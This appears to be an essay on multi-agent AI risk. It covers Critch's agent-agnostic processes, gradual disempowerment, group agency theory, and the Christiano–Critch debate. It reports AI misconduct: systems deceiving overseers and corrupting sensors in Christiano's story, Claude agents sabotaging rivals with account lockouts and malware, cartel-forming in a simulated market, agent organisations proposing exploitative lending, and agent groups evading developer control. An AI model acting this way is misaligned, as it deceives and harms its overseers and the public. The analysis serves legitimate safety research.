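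Someone who knows about a loop can predict some features of its outcome but not others. On the ants' bridge with two equal branches, one could predict that most of the ants would end up on the same branch, but not which one. Similarly, competition might make it likely that payments will become automated without determining whether banks or digital currencies will handle them.

### Two explanations of the same disaster

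Critch gives two explanations of how the production web destroys humanity. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents did it together, each playing a significant part and none being primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and then drove them extinct.

Critch considers the agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of a human body, and values each for the remedy it suggests. The agent-focused remedy is to give all the agents strong enough preferences against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, although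 he says more work is needed on what a tolerable level would be.

The first remedy has to cover all companies because, if competition is strong enough, giving most of them good preferences won't help. The remaining companies will take their customers. Paul Christiano's agent-first reply to the essay is that the story could hardly happen unless the companies' AI systems also failed to do what their owners wanted.

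Critch's two explanations differ both in whether they cite the agents or their environment and in whether they describe separate companies or the whole economy. Competitive pressure, like the number of foxes around the rabbit, is part of each company's environment and also a property of the group. An individualist could therefore accept that competition explains the disaster. (Critch himself avoids treating the process as an agent, which he thinks would cause more confusion than it is worth.)

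In a comment on the essay, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, put more emphasis on roles. He wrote that a process is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, do more than particular agents to explain the decisions that shape its course. To understand such a process, he would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to gain control of their regulators. He would give less weight to what a particular company might do.

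Gilbert concludes that AI companies may need new forms of antitrust enforcement. This remedy and Critch's would both act on the market rather than on particular companies, but they could push it in opposite directions, because antitrust law usually tries to increase competition, while Critch wants to reduce the pressure that competition creates. To change a process, we would need to know how it worked, even if we already knew that it did not depend on who carried it out.

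### Structural risk

Two years before Critch's essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar argument about policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people tended to divide the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Both categories focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for cases where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

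One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

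The pressure makes the engineers' decision easier to understand, but a single case can't show that other engineers would have done the same. A risk can also easily pass the test of changing one agent. Replacing one greedy agent doesn't save the lake, but replacing all five does. A risk can therefore seem structural when it depends on a disposition that all the agents share. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) notes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

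Critch cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk as an earlier success in thinking about AI without focusing on particular agents, but he thinks they paid little attention to the control loops that keep a process going. Their account explains why dealing with one agent may fail, and his adds a reason why the process might recover even after several agents are dealt with.

### Gradual disempowerment

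Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Another reason, which they think is easy to overlook, is that these systems can't work without people. For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour, so workers have money to spend and companies have a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders.

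If AI does most of the work, institutions will no longer depend on people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could then permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions. In Critch's terms, the need for human workers is a control loop that pulls institutions back towards human interests, and AI could remove it. Critch describes the pressure towards automation in detail in the production web scenario, but gives much less attention to what has held that pressure in check.

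*Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why one institution might be unable to rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, so they keep their place in the economy. But they have less influence over the government, because it no longer needs their taxes and they now depend on its payments.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process could slow down, split or reverse. This is a serious objection to any claim that the process is robust, because organised resistance could form its own control loop.

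Kulveit and colleagues suggest that resistance might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and because AI surveillance could help governments prevent effective protest. These reasons don't establish how strong the resistance would be, and neither do Jedlička's historical examples, which he describes as mainly heuristic.

Measurements could show the direction of change. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend monitoring how many people remain in the coalitions that decide outcomes. They also want organisations to check whether they could still return decisions to people, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. If organisations regularly reversed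 automation and stayed in business, that would be good evidence against a strong control loop.

### Telling a process from a run of similar choices

A hundred companies might automate their management within two years because competition forced them to, or because each found the software cheaper and would have bought it even without a rival. If AI agents made the decisions, they might also have been copies of one model that reached the same conclusion from the same information. The order of events could be identical in all three cases, so a record of what happened would not show whether the process was a RAAP.

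Interventions could separate these explanations.

| Change | If competition drives automation | If similar managers are making similar choices |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies refuse to automate | They lose business, then automate or shrink | They carry on much as before |
| Managers with different aims take over | Most companies automate anyway | Many companies stop automating |
| Competition eases but the managers stay | Automation slows | Automation continues |

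The last change is probably the most informative, because it interferes with the supposed loop without changing the agents. But it is hard to make this change without also changing something else. A subsidy that protects companies from competition also gives them more money, which they might spend on automation. The experiment would then change two things at once, as it would if the experimenter announced a quota in the agents' instructions.

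When managers are replaced, the number of replacements matters. A loop may cancel out the effect of a few unusual agents but not of many, so an experimenter should increase their share gradually and see when the outcome changes. A process that still continues when nine in ten agents are different depends much less on its agents than one that stops at two in ten. Being agent-agnostic is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls a process a RAAP should state which agents the claim covers and how many of them could be different without stopping the process.

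Some evidence comes from real markets, though it is hard to interpret. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where only two or three sellers competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

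A control loop could explain the rise in margins. If a seller cuts its price and its rivals immediately match the cut, the seller gains few customers and has little reason to try again. But similar algorithms might also have settled on high prices without responding to one another, and the rise alone can't rule that out. A better test would be to make one seller cut its price for a week and see whether the others match it and whether prices later recover.

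### Acting on the setting

If a process depends little on who takes part, a remedy has to change the setting. The Australian report describes how organisations that deploy AI agents could do this. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in systems of agents can't be reduced to failures of individual agents, so governance has to cover the whole system. They warn that when agents share a resource, an organisation whose agents hold back will quickly lose out to those whose agents take more. The same happens in the lake, where three agents take whatever the other two leave.

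People who hold this view propose building limits into the infrastructure that all the agents use. Quotas, prices or rationing would control how much each agent could take. If total use passed a threshold, an automatic circuit breaker would slow the agents down or pause the whole system. The agents would not know what triggers the breaker, so they couldn't plan around it. In an online marketplace, monitoring all the sellers together could reveal prices that rise in step even when the sellers exchange no messages.

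Reid and colleagues also recommend controls on the agents themselves, such as limiting their permissions and requiring a person to approve large transactions. They therefore combine the two kinds of remedy that Critch called complementary. They offer these controls as options for organisations to consider, which is not evidence of how well any of them works.

Who can apply a control depends on who governs the setting. An organisation that runs all the agents can apply every control itself. When several organisations share a platform, its operator has to impose common limits or the organisations have to agree on them. Common limits are especially important for price-fixing, because the organisations whose agents do it usually profit from it. On the open internet, no central authority can set a limit for everyone, so control depends on voluntary standards and shared public infrastructure. For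 example, the small code-hosting sites that went offline under competing download programs could each restrict the requests they accepted, but none could make the programs' operators agree on a limit.

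## The view that the agents' own dispositions explain the outcome

On the agent-first view, a setting may permit a bad outcome, but agents still have to bring it about. Nothing about the small code-hosting sites forced the programs that knocked them offline to download as much as they could. If the programs had downloaded more slowly, they would have done no harm, even without a limit.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training language models on human feedback, defended this view in 2021 in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He and Critch argued about the production web, the story in which competing automated companies gradually drive humanity extinct.

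### Companies that serve their owners

Christiano calls an AI system aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose the systems running each company in the production web are aligned with its shareholders. The company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, because all of this makes its shareholders richer. Christiano asked at what step it would start using its resources against them. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not what they finally do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned company would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it had to build factories. It would also tell its board what was going wrong.

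Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far below 1. Even ten thousand decisions that each preserve 99.99% of what the owners care about would together preserve only about 37% of it.

He also described how competition could make the shortfall larger. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly so that the board can correct it. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and decides to do without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

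Christiano did not accept that this chief executive was aligned to begin with. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "misaligned" means. Another commenter suggested making it more substantial by asking how hard the system would be to correct. If a few people could fix it in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but Christiano's description fits better if fixing it would take much of the effort that went into training it.

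They also disagreed about how large an advantage a company or culture gains by ignoring human values. Christiano thought it was tiny. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000 times larger. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy. Critch replied that people who wanted to keep their influence would often find it easiest to copy the ruthless companies or invest in them, which would spread those companies' methods. Christiano asked why the ruthless companies had been better at gaining influence to begin with, and he was still asking for a concrete example near the end of the exchange.

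Christiano and Critch never settled their disagreement. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Critch agreed that better alignment would help. They doubted that they could agree on how alignment affects the timing of deployment, and left readers to judge. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the story was plausible only with both misalignment and a failure to coordinate, and Critch agreed. On this reading, the production web is like the lake without a quota, which collapses only if the agents also overfish.

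Christiano's question seems to defeat one version of the environment-first view, in which competition alone turns agents against the people they serve. But the question is effective partly because everyone in Critch's story dies, including the shareholders. In a milder disaster that harmed only people who owned no shares, every company could still serve its owners faithfully. Safe agents may also form an unsafe group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible, or accept correction, even when each of its members is corrigible.

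### Machines that make things look good

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted soon after Critch's essay, gives his own account of how things might go wrong. In the story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People can no longer evaluate the systems' plans, so they judge the systems by results. There are some embarrassing failures early on. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to fake excellent earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it look reassuring.

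Each time people discover a deception, they penalise the systems and add more cameras, audits and audits of the auditors. The systems learn to make sure that nothing will look wrong even a year later. For a long time this works, and people are healthier and richer. But AI systems also build and maintain the sensors. Eventually they corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

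In the comments, Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they produce a world that looks good in hindsight. The outcome is what each machine was aiming for, repeated across the economy, and no machine tried to help people but failed because of how it interacted with the others. He therefore thinks it makes sense to intervene on what the machines are trying to do.

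Christiano (2026) now thinks real systems are developing something like this disposition. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie for them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

An environment-first reader can point out that Christiano's story also depends on competition. For quite some time after people stop understanding the automated economy, they could still shut it down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using AI when rivals do. Competition therefore helps explain why people give these machines so much power, but not why the machines use it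 to falsify the records.

### Rewards need agents that want them

Explanations that cite incentives assume something about the agents' dispositions, even though they seem to refer only to the environment. A fine in coins restrains only agents that want coins, so anyone who explains the lake's survival by the fine is assuming that the agents want them. The same is true of explanations that cite profits, prices or scores.

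The strength of that disposition matters too, so the size of the fine isn't enough to predict whether an agent will stop at 10 tons. The agents earn one coin per ton and pay a fine of three coins for each ton above 10, so they lose two coins on each extra ton. Suppose one agent also has instructions to keep a cannery supplied, and treats each ton as worth another five coins. It then gains the equivalent of three coins from each extra ton, and will keep fishing unless the fine is raised above six coins per ton.

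Training can change how agents respond to the same incentives. Anderson reports that Anthropic's Claude models lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, but that this behaviour stopped with a later model, for which the company had dropped certain business training and training to resist hostile agents.

One reply is that the assumed disposition is often too common to explain anything. If the agents in two lakes all want coins and only one lake has a fine, the fine is the difference between the lakes, so on Lipton's account it explains why that lake survived. This is a good reply when all the agents that might have been there share the disposition. That is a risky assumption for AI agents, because a developer can change what a model responds to between versions.

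The argument also applies only to incentives. A quota in the code restrains agents regardless of what they want, and the controllers in Shkolnikov's dish ended up staying near the food without wanting it.

During training, developers reward some of a model's outputs and adjust the model to make similar outputs more likely. This works even if the model has no goals at the start. The disposition that an incentive relies on may therefore come from an earlier environment.

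But the same training can produce different dispositions. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* lists several possibilities for a model that has learned to score well. Its goal might be to make things look good to people, and it would then have to corrupt the world's sensors to be sure of success. Its goal might instead be to maximize only its own score, which would require seizing only the machines it runs on. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it has enough power, when it could ignore the sensors and simply stop people from taking its resources back. All three models would do well in training, so knowing only what the training rewarded would not be enough to tell which one it had produced.

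### When the surroundings are other agents

Suppose ten companies compete, and each automates as soon as at least one rival has. Once all ten have automated, each can truthfully say that its rivals left it no choice. But the ten explanations together don't tell us why the industry automated, because under the same rule, none of the companies would have automated if no company had gone first. To explain why all of them automated rather than none, we have to identify a company that was willing to go first or an event that pushed one to do so.

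The competitive pressure on each company consists of what the other companies do. The population as a whole has no outside competitors, so explaining its behaviour by competitive pressure may only postpone the question of why the agents behave as they do.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this clearly. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to translate a program on a fourth machine into a different programming language. At first none of the agents knew about the others. Over four hours, each found that something kept undoing its work. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the study, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and disabled rival accounts in response. Anderson reports that some even wrote self-replicating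 malware to sabotage the others.

Each agent's environment was hostile because the other two agents responded to interference the same way it did. Three agents inclined to stop and ask who else was working on the program might have avoided the conflict. But the researchers had given the agents a single program to work on and instructions that could not all succeed. The same agents would have had nothing to fight over if each had worked on a separate copy of the program.

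Someone who puts the environment first can make the same point about markets. Each trader's environment includes the other traders, but it also includes the auction's rules, which determine which bids stand. Past actions can also matter after the agents responsible have gone, as the early ants' trail did on the bridge. Even among the ten companies, a fall in the price of software might have started everything. The agent-first argument succeeds where "the environment" means only how everyone else is behaving, but where it means a rule, a resource or a trace, the explanation doesn't lead directly back to the agents.

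### Agents that can change the rules

An ant taking a detour cannot see where the path leads, and Gode and Sunder's random traders could not have agreed to close the market early. More capable agents can foresee a bad outcome and try to prevent it by bargaining over new rules, making commitments that others can check, or refusing to take part. If they do none of these things, then on the agent-first view we need to explain why.

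Several commenters put this question to Critch. One asked why an automated chief executive would not take the problem to its board, propose a way for all the companies to slow down, and start negotiating with the others, many of which would want the same deal. Another argued that people with aligned AI systems could leave the design of cooperative ones to them. A third pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that they were about to die, they would have a strong reason to reach an agreement, and there would be few enough of them to make one feasible.

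These are good reasons to doubt that results about ants or random traders carry over to capable agents. But foresight and loyalty aren't always enough, as a version of the lake shows. Suppose five agents each serve a different owner, and each owner wants as much fish as possible over two years. If four agents insist on taking 12 tons a month, the fifth does better by taking 2. The group then takes 50 tons a month, the lake survives, and the fifth agent gets 48 tons over the two years. If it also takes 12, it gets only 32 tons before the fish run out. However, each agent would rather be one of the four, who get 288 tons each. So all five have a reason to keep taking 12 and hope another agent takes less. If they all do this for two months, only 40 tons remain, and four agents taking 12 each would empty the lake even if the fifth took nothing.

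All five agents understand the lake perfectly and none betrays its owner. They could avoid the disaster by agreeing on 10 tons each, but only if the setting gives them a way to talk and some assurance that the others will keep their word. Commitment can also make things worse, because an agent that irreversibly commits to 12 tons forces the others to give way, and if all five commit at once the lake is lost. One of Critch's commenters described a similar problem in war, where military AI systems make hair-trigger threats that they sincerely believe serve their side. The reply was that systems good enough to be trusted with such decisions should also be good at predicting where the threats would lead.

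Skill at bargaining is a disposition, so the agent-first view can explain some of these failures. But that skill is not always welcome. Critch feared that automated companies would become very good at making deals about production but remain bad at making deals to protect people. Anderson similarly wants agents that can cooperate without starting to collude.

Refusal is the weakest of the three remedies when an agent acts alone, since others may take what it leaves. It would be much more powerful if every agent refused at once. People have to organise to do this, but AI agents might only need a shared disposition.

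### Many copies of one disposition

Unlike a thousand people, who each have a different character, a thousand AI agents may all have the same one because they may all be copies of the same model. If that model is disposed to act a certain way in a situation, its copies will tend to act that way wherever the situation occurs.

Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of being greedy, meaning it takes 12 tons of fish a month instead of 10. Five agents from five unrelated developers would include 0.5 greedy agents on average, and so would five copies of one model, but the copies would be either all greedy or all restrained.

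| | Five unrelated models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one greedy agent | 41% | 10% |
| At least three greedy agents | 0.9% | 10% |
| Five greedy agents | 0.001% | 10% |

In the usual lake of 100 tons, one greedy agent is enough to cause a collapse, so the copies are safer. A lake that holds 110 tons can, when full, replace a catch of 55 tons a month, so it survives two greedy agents but not three. There, the copies are more than ten times as likely to cause a collapse. Whether a shared disposition is dangerous therefore depends on how many failures the setting can absorb.

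When agents are copies of one model, it is also easy to mistake the model's disposition for an effect of the setting. An experimenter might run a thousand lakes without a quota, each with five copies of one model under different names and roles, and see every lake collapse. Like the twelve copies of one trading program, the 5,000 agents would be a single test of what models do in such a lake, so the result would not show that a lake without a quota always collapses.

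The same mistake is possible when something in the environment triggers the agents' behaviour. Anderson distinguishes two ways in which many copies might go wrong together. In one, bad behaviour or ideas spread from agent to agent, which Papadopoulos and colleagues found to be easy to mitigate at present. In the other, many agents come across the same thing, such as a file in a company's shared code, and are all affected in the same way. An investigator would find that all the agents that read the file misbehaved and no others did. The file would be a cause, but it might have had no effect on a different model. To find out, the investigator would have to show the same file to agents built on other models.

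Copies of the same model can have different goals. The three Claude agents that sabotaged one another were the same model with different instructions. They shared a way of dealing with interference, and this produced a conflict instead of a common plan.

Those who favour the environmental explanation can reply that the shared disposition itself has an environmental cause. If companies all choose the same model because it is the cheapest or the best, the market explains why the population is so uniform. How that population behaves still depends on the model they chose. But the reply suggests that a buyer can reduce the risk without improving any model, by using more than one. Anderson recommends this for AI monitors, which should use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor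 too.

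## The view that the group is itself an agent

People often treat groups as agents when they talk about what a company is planning or what a country wants. If a group of AI agents were itself an agent, its aims could explain its behaviour even if no member shared them. A developer who checked each member separately might then never find those aims.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued influentially that a group can be an agent even though it is only individuals organised in a certain way. Their argument starts from a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges.

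### Three judges and a contract

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
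| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law, the defendant loses, although most of the judges think the defendant should win.

A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. In another of Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund safety equipment. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so the group will make the sacrifice if it bases its decision on its votes on the conditions.

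Voting only on conclusions just delays the problem. Pettit points out that a group's earlier decisions will sooner or later imply an answer to a new question, and a vote on that question may contradict that answer. The group must then either be inconsistent or overrule its members on some question.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that other voting methods have the same difficulty. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, lists four conditions that no method can meet all at once when the questions are logically connected. The conditions are that the method works for any consistent views the members might hold, always gives complete and consistent answers, counts all members equally, and decides each question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

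A group can avoid inconsistent answers by requiring a larger majority. With three connected questions, more than two-thirds of the members must agree on each answer. Fewer than a third then reject each answer, so at least one member accepts all three, and the answers are consistent because that member's views are. But in this court all three judges would have to agree on each answer, so it would decide nothing. List and Pettit prefer to drop the requirement that each answer depend only on the votes on that question, which allows the court to infer liability from its other two answers.

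Dietrich and List (2026) extend the analysis to questions with numerical answers in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, and note that it is relevant to non-human groups. Suppose three AI agents forecast a company's income, spending and surplus in millions of dollars. The first predicts 10, 4 and 6, the second 8, 7 and 1, and the third 5, 3 and 2. The medians are 8, 4 and 2, but an income of 8 and spending of 4 would leave a surplus of 4, not 2. Dietrich and List still find that taking the median works reasonably well overall.

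### Who controls the verdict?

List and Pettit get from consistent views to agency by adopting a theory from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this theory, something is an agent if the best way to interpret and predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires. Its beliefs should be consistent and mostly true, and it should act on them. List and Pettit argue that judges' views alone can't explain what a court does, because two courts whose judges hold identical views can reach opposite verdicts.

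The two courts differ only in their voting procedure, a rule that all the judges share. Under the definitions used here, that rule is part of the judges' environment, so someone who explains collective behaviour mainly by the environment could accept the whole example. To show that the court is an agent, one would also have to show that it keeps its views consistent and acts on them as new cases arise.

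Moen objects that the members may control the outcome after all, because they can vote strategically. Judge A thinks there was a contract but that the defendant didn't break it. If A cares only about the verdict and knows that the court will infer it from the votes on the other questions, A can vote that there was no contract. The court then finds for the defendant, as A wanted. Moen's example is a committee deciding whether to give an academic a permanent job, where the votes follow the same pattern.

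| | Court infers the verdict | Court votes on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judges vote sincerely | Liable | Not liable |
| Judges care only about the verdict | Not liable | Not liable |
| Judges care only about the contract and the breach | Liable | Liable |

The procedure changes the verdict only if the judges vote sincerely. Otherwise, their preferences determine the verdict, and Moen concludes that we should explain it by those preferences rather than by a group mind.

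This objection is a good one when members have a stake in the result and know how the others will vote, as Moen assumes. It may not apply to three AI reviewers that can't see each other's votes and report what they find. But agents trained to get results might well learn to misreport. An investigator could test for this by changing the procedure and keeping the same agents. If the verdicts didn't change in cases like this one, the members would probably be in control.

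### A causal test for group agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a more general test, under which a group counts as an agent if treating it as a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including after an intervention. The test doesn't require the members to have shared intentions.

The analysis starts with a causal game, a model of what affects what when agents interact. Some of its variables are events, such as an agent's choice or the reward that follows. Each event has a mechanism that determines how it comes about. In the lake example, the mechanism behind an agent's catch is its policy on how much to take, and the mechanism behind next month's stock is the rate at which fish breed. Mechanisms can affect one another, so an agent might change its policy if the breeding rate changed.

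In the main version of the theory, a mechanism is an agent with a particular goal if it always produces a policy that serves that goal as well as any other policy would. If *c* stands for all the other mechanisms and *U* measures how well an outcome meets the goal, the policy *s* must satisfy

s ∈ arg max over s′ of E[U | s′, c]

This means that no alternative policy *s′* has a higher expected value of *U*. If every outcome satisfies a goal equally, even a stone meets this condition for that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it would also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

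To test whether a group is an agent, an investigator builds a simpler model in which one variable represents everything the members do together. The investigator also specifies how events and interventions in the detailed model translate into the simpler one. The simpler model is valid if making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change and then making it in the simpler model. This relation between the models is called causal abstraction. If the variable that represents the group is an agent in a valid simpler model, the members can be treated as one agent.

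Five agents that each take 10 tons a month from a full lake together catch as much as a single agent that wanted the largest sustainable catch. But if the fish increased by half each month instead of doubling, that single agent would cut its catch from 50 tons to about 33. If the five agents kept taking 50, it would be wrong to attribute the goal of the largest sustainable catch to the group.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' policies responds to changes in the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on, and that every change in the simpler model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. Five programs that take 10 tons however fast the fish breed therefore can't form a group that aims to preserve the lake.

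### Groups that pass and groups that fail

Some AI systems learn using two components, called an actor and a critic. The critic is trained to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither component's goal is to get the reward.

Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.34 for one action and 0.58 for another, so the actor chooses the second. If the experimenter changes the average rewards to 0.66 and 0.42, the critic will revise its predictions and the actor will switch. Together they respond as a single agent seeking the reward would, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that their one-step version of the system passes the test. This solves a puzzle raised by an earlier method of analysis, which suggested that neither component had an incentive to influence the world, although the whole system clearly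 seems to have one.

The members of a group can share a goal without forming an agent. For example, two agents might each choose 0 or 1. Each gets one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair would act like that single agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice.

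In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voted on how much to pollute. The citizens had different goals, since they disagreed about how much pollution was worth having. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared this method with predicting that pollution would stay the same.

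| How each country decides | Error when treated as an agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments encourage honest votes, and the country maximises its citizens' total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The payment system's success was partly guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives the same kind of formula that the researchers used for a country. The median vote is better evidence, because the formula was not guaranteed to fit it. Under the random rule, a country follows one person's preferences each time, but that person keeps changing, so no fixed set of aims predicts what the country will do.

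The citizens were the same in all three cases. If the countries using the median vote were group agents, the voting rule helped make them so. A group's aims may explain what it does, and its members' environment may explain why it has those aims.

### Organisations that behave worse than a single agent

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their theory on simple models, not on groups of language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared organisations of language-model agents with a single agent using the same model, on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical behaviour. The study didn't test for group agency.

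Ten tasks involved an AI consultancy and were based on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies or individuals. Agents with roles such as research director and web search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote a proposal for the client. In the other two tasks, a manager divided programming work among several coding agents. One team had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, although false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis while keeping costs down.

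The single agent received the same tasks. For the consultancy, it also received a list of the roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion between them, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference. Another language model then graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using an ethics scale based on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a 1-to-7 ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

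In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from lending and pointed out that poorer customers and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. A single agent refused to exploit them and suggested fairer loans. An organisation of agents proposed using low-income postcodes to find such customers and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

The gap depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the organisations' ethics disadvantage on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 arrangements of the consultancy that varied in size, roles and lines of communication, and the gap depended much less on these than on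 the model.

### Worse members or a worse group?

Anderson cites these results when discussing the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and suggests two overlapping explanations. Interaction may have made each agent less aligned, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members.

Shen and colleagues' transcripts suggest another explanation for their results, that dividing up the work separated the ethical problem from the agents best placed to notice it. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents asked only for financial projections or web searches did those tasks without considering the ethics. When some agents objected, others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. This explanation doesn't require any agent's dispositions to change or the organisation to have an aim of its own.

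There is also some evidence that interaction affected the members. When one agent proposed something unethical, others often added warnings to the proposal, whereas a single agent on the same task would switch to a different plan. An experimenter could investigate this by copying an agent and its memory halfway through a project, then asking the copy to do the whole task alone. If it did worse than a new copy that had the same facts but had never dealt with the others, the interaction had probably changed its behaviour.

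If the division of work causes the gap, giving every agent the full request and all the objections should narrow it. To test for group agency, the experimenter would need to change which actions achieve the organisation's supposed aim. If that aim is profit, the organisation should switch to an ethical plan when that becomes more profitable, and find another way to make money when the agent behind the original plan is removed. The experimenter could infer the organisation's apparent aim from its responses to half of these changes and check how well that aim predicts its responses to the rest.

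The published transcripts can't replace such experiments. An organisation that continues its work by leaving out the agents that object looks purposeful, but each remaining agent might simply have stopped emailing colleagues who weren't helping with its own part.

### Would groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of agents acting outside their developers' control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them, for three reasons. Agents with ambitious goals need more resources, so they are more likely to look for help and form groups. Within a group, an agent that acquires an ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. When developers shut some groups down, the surviving groups will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

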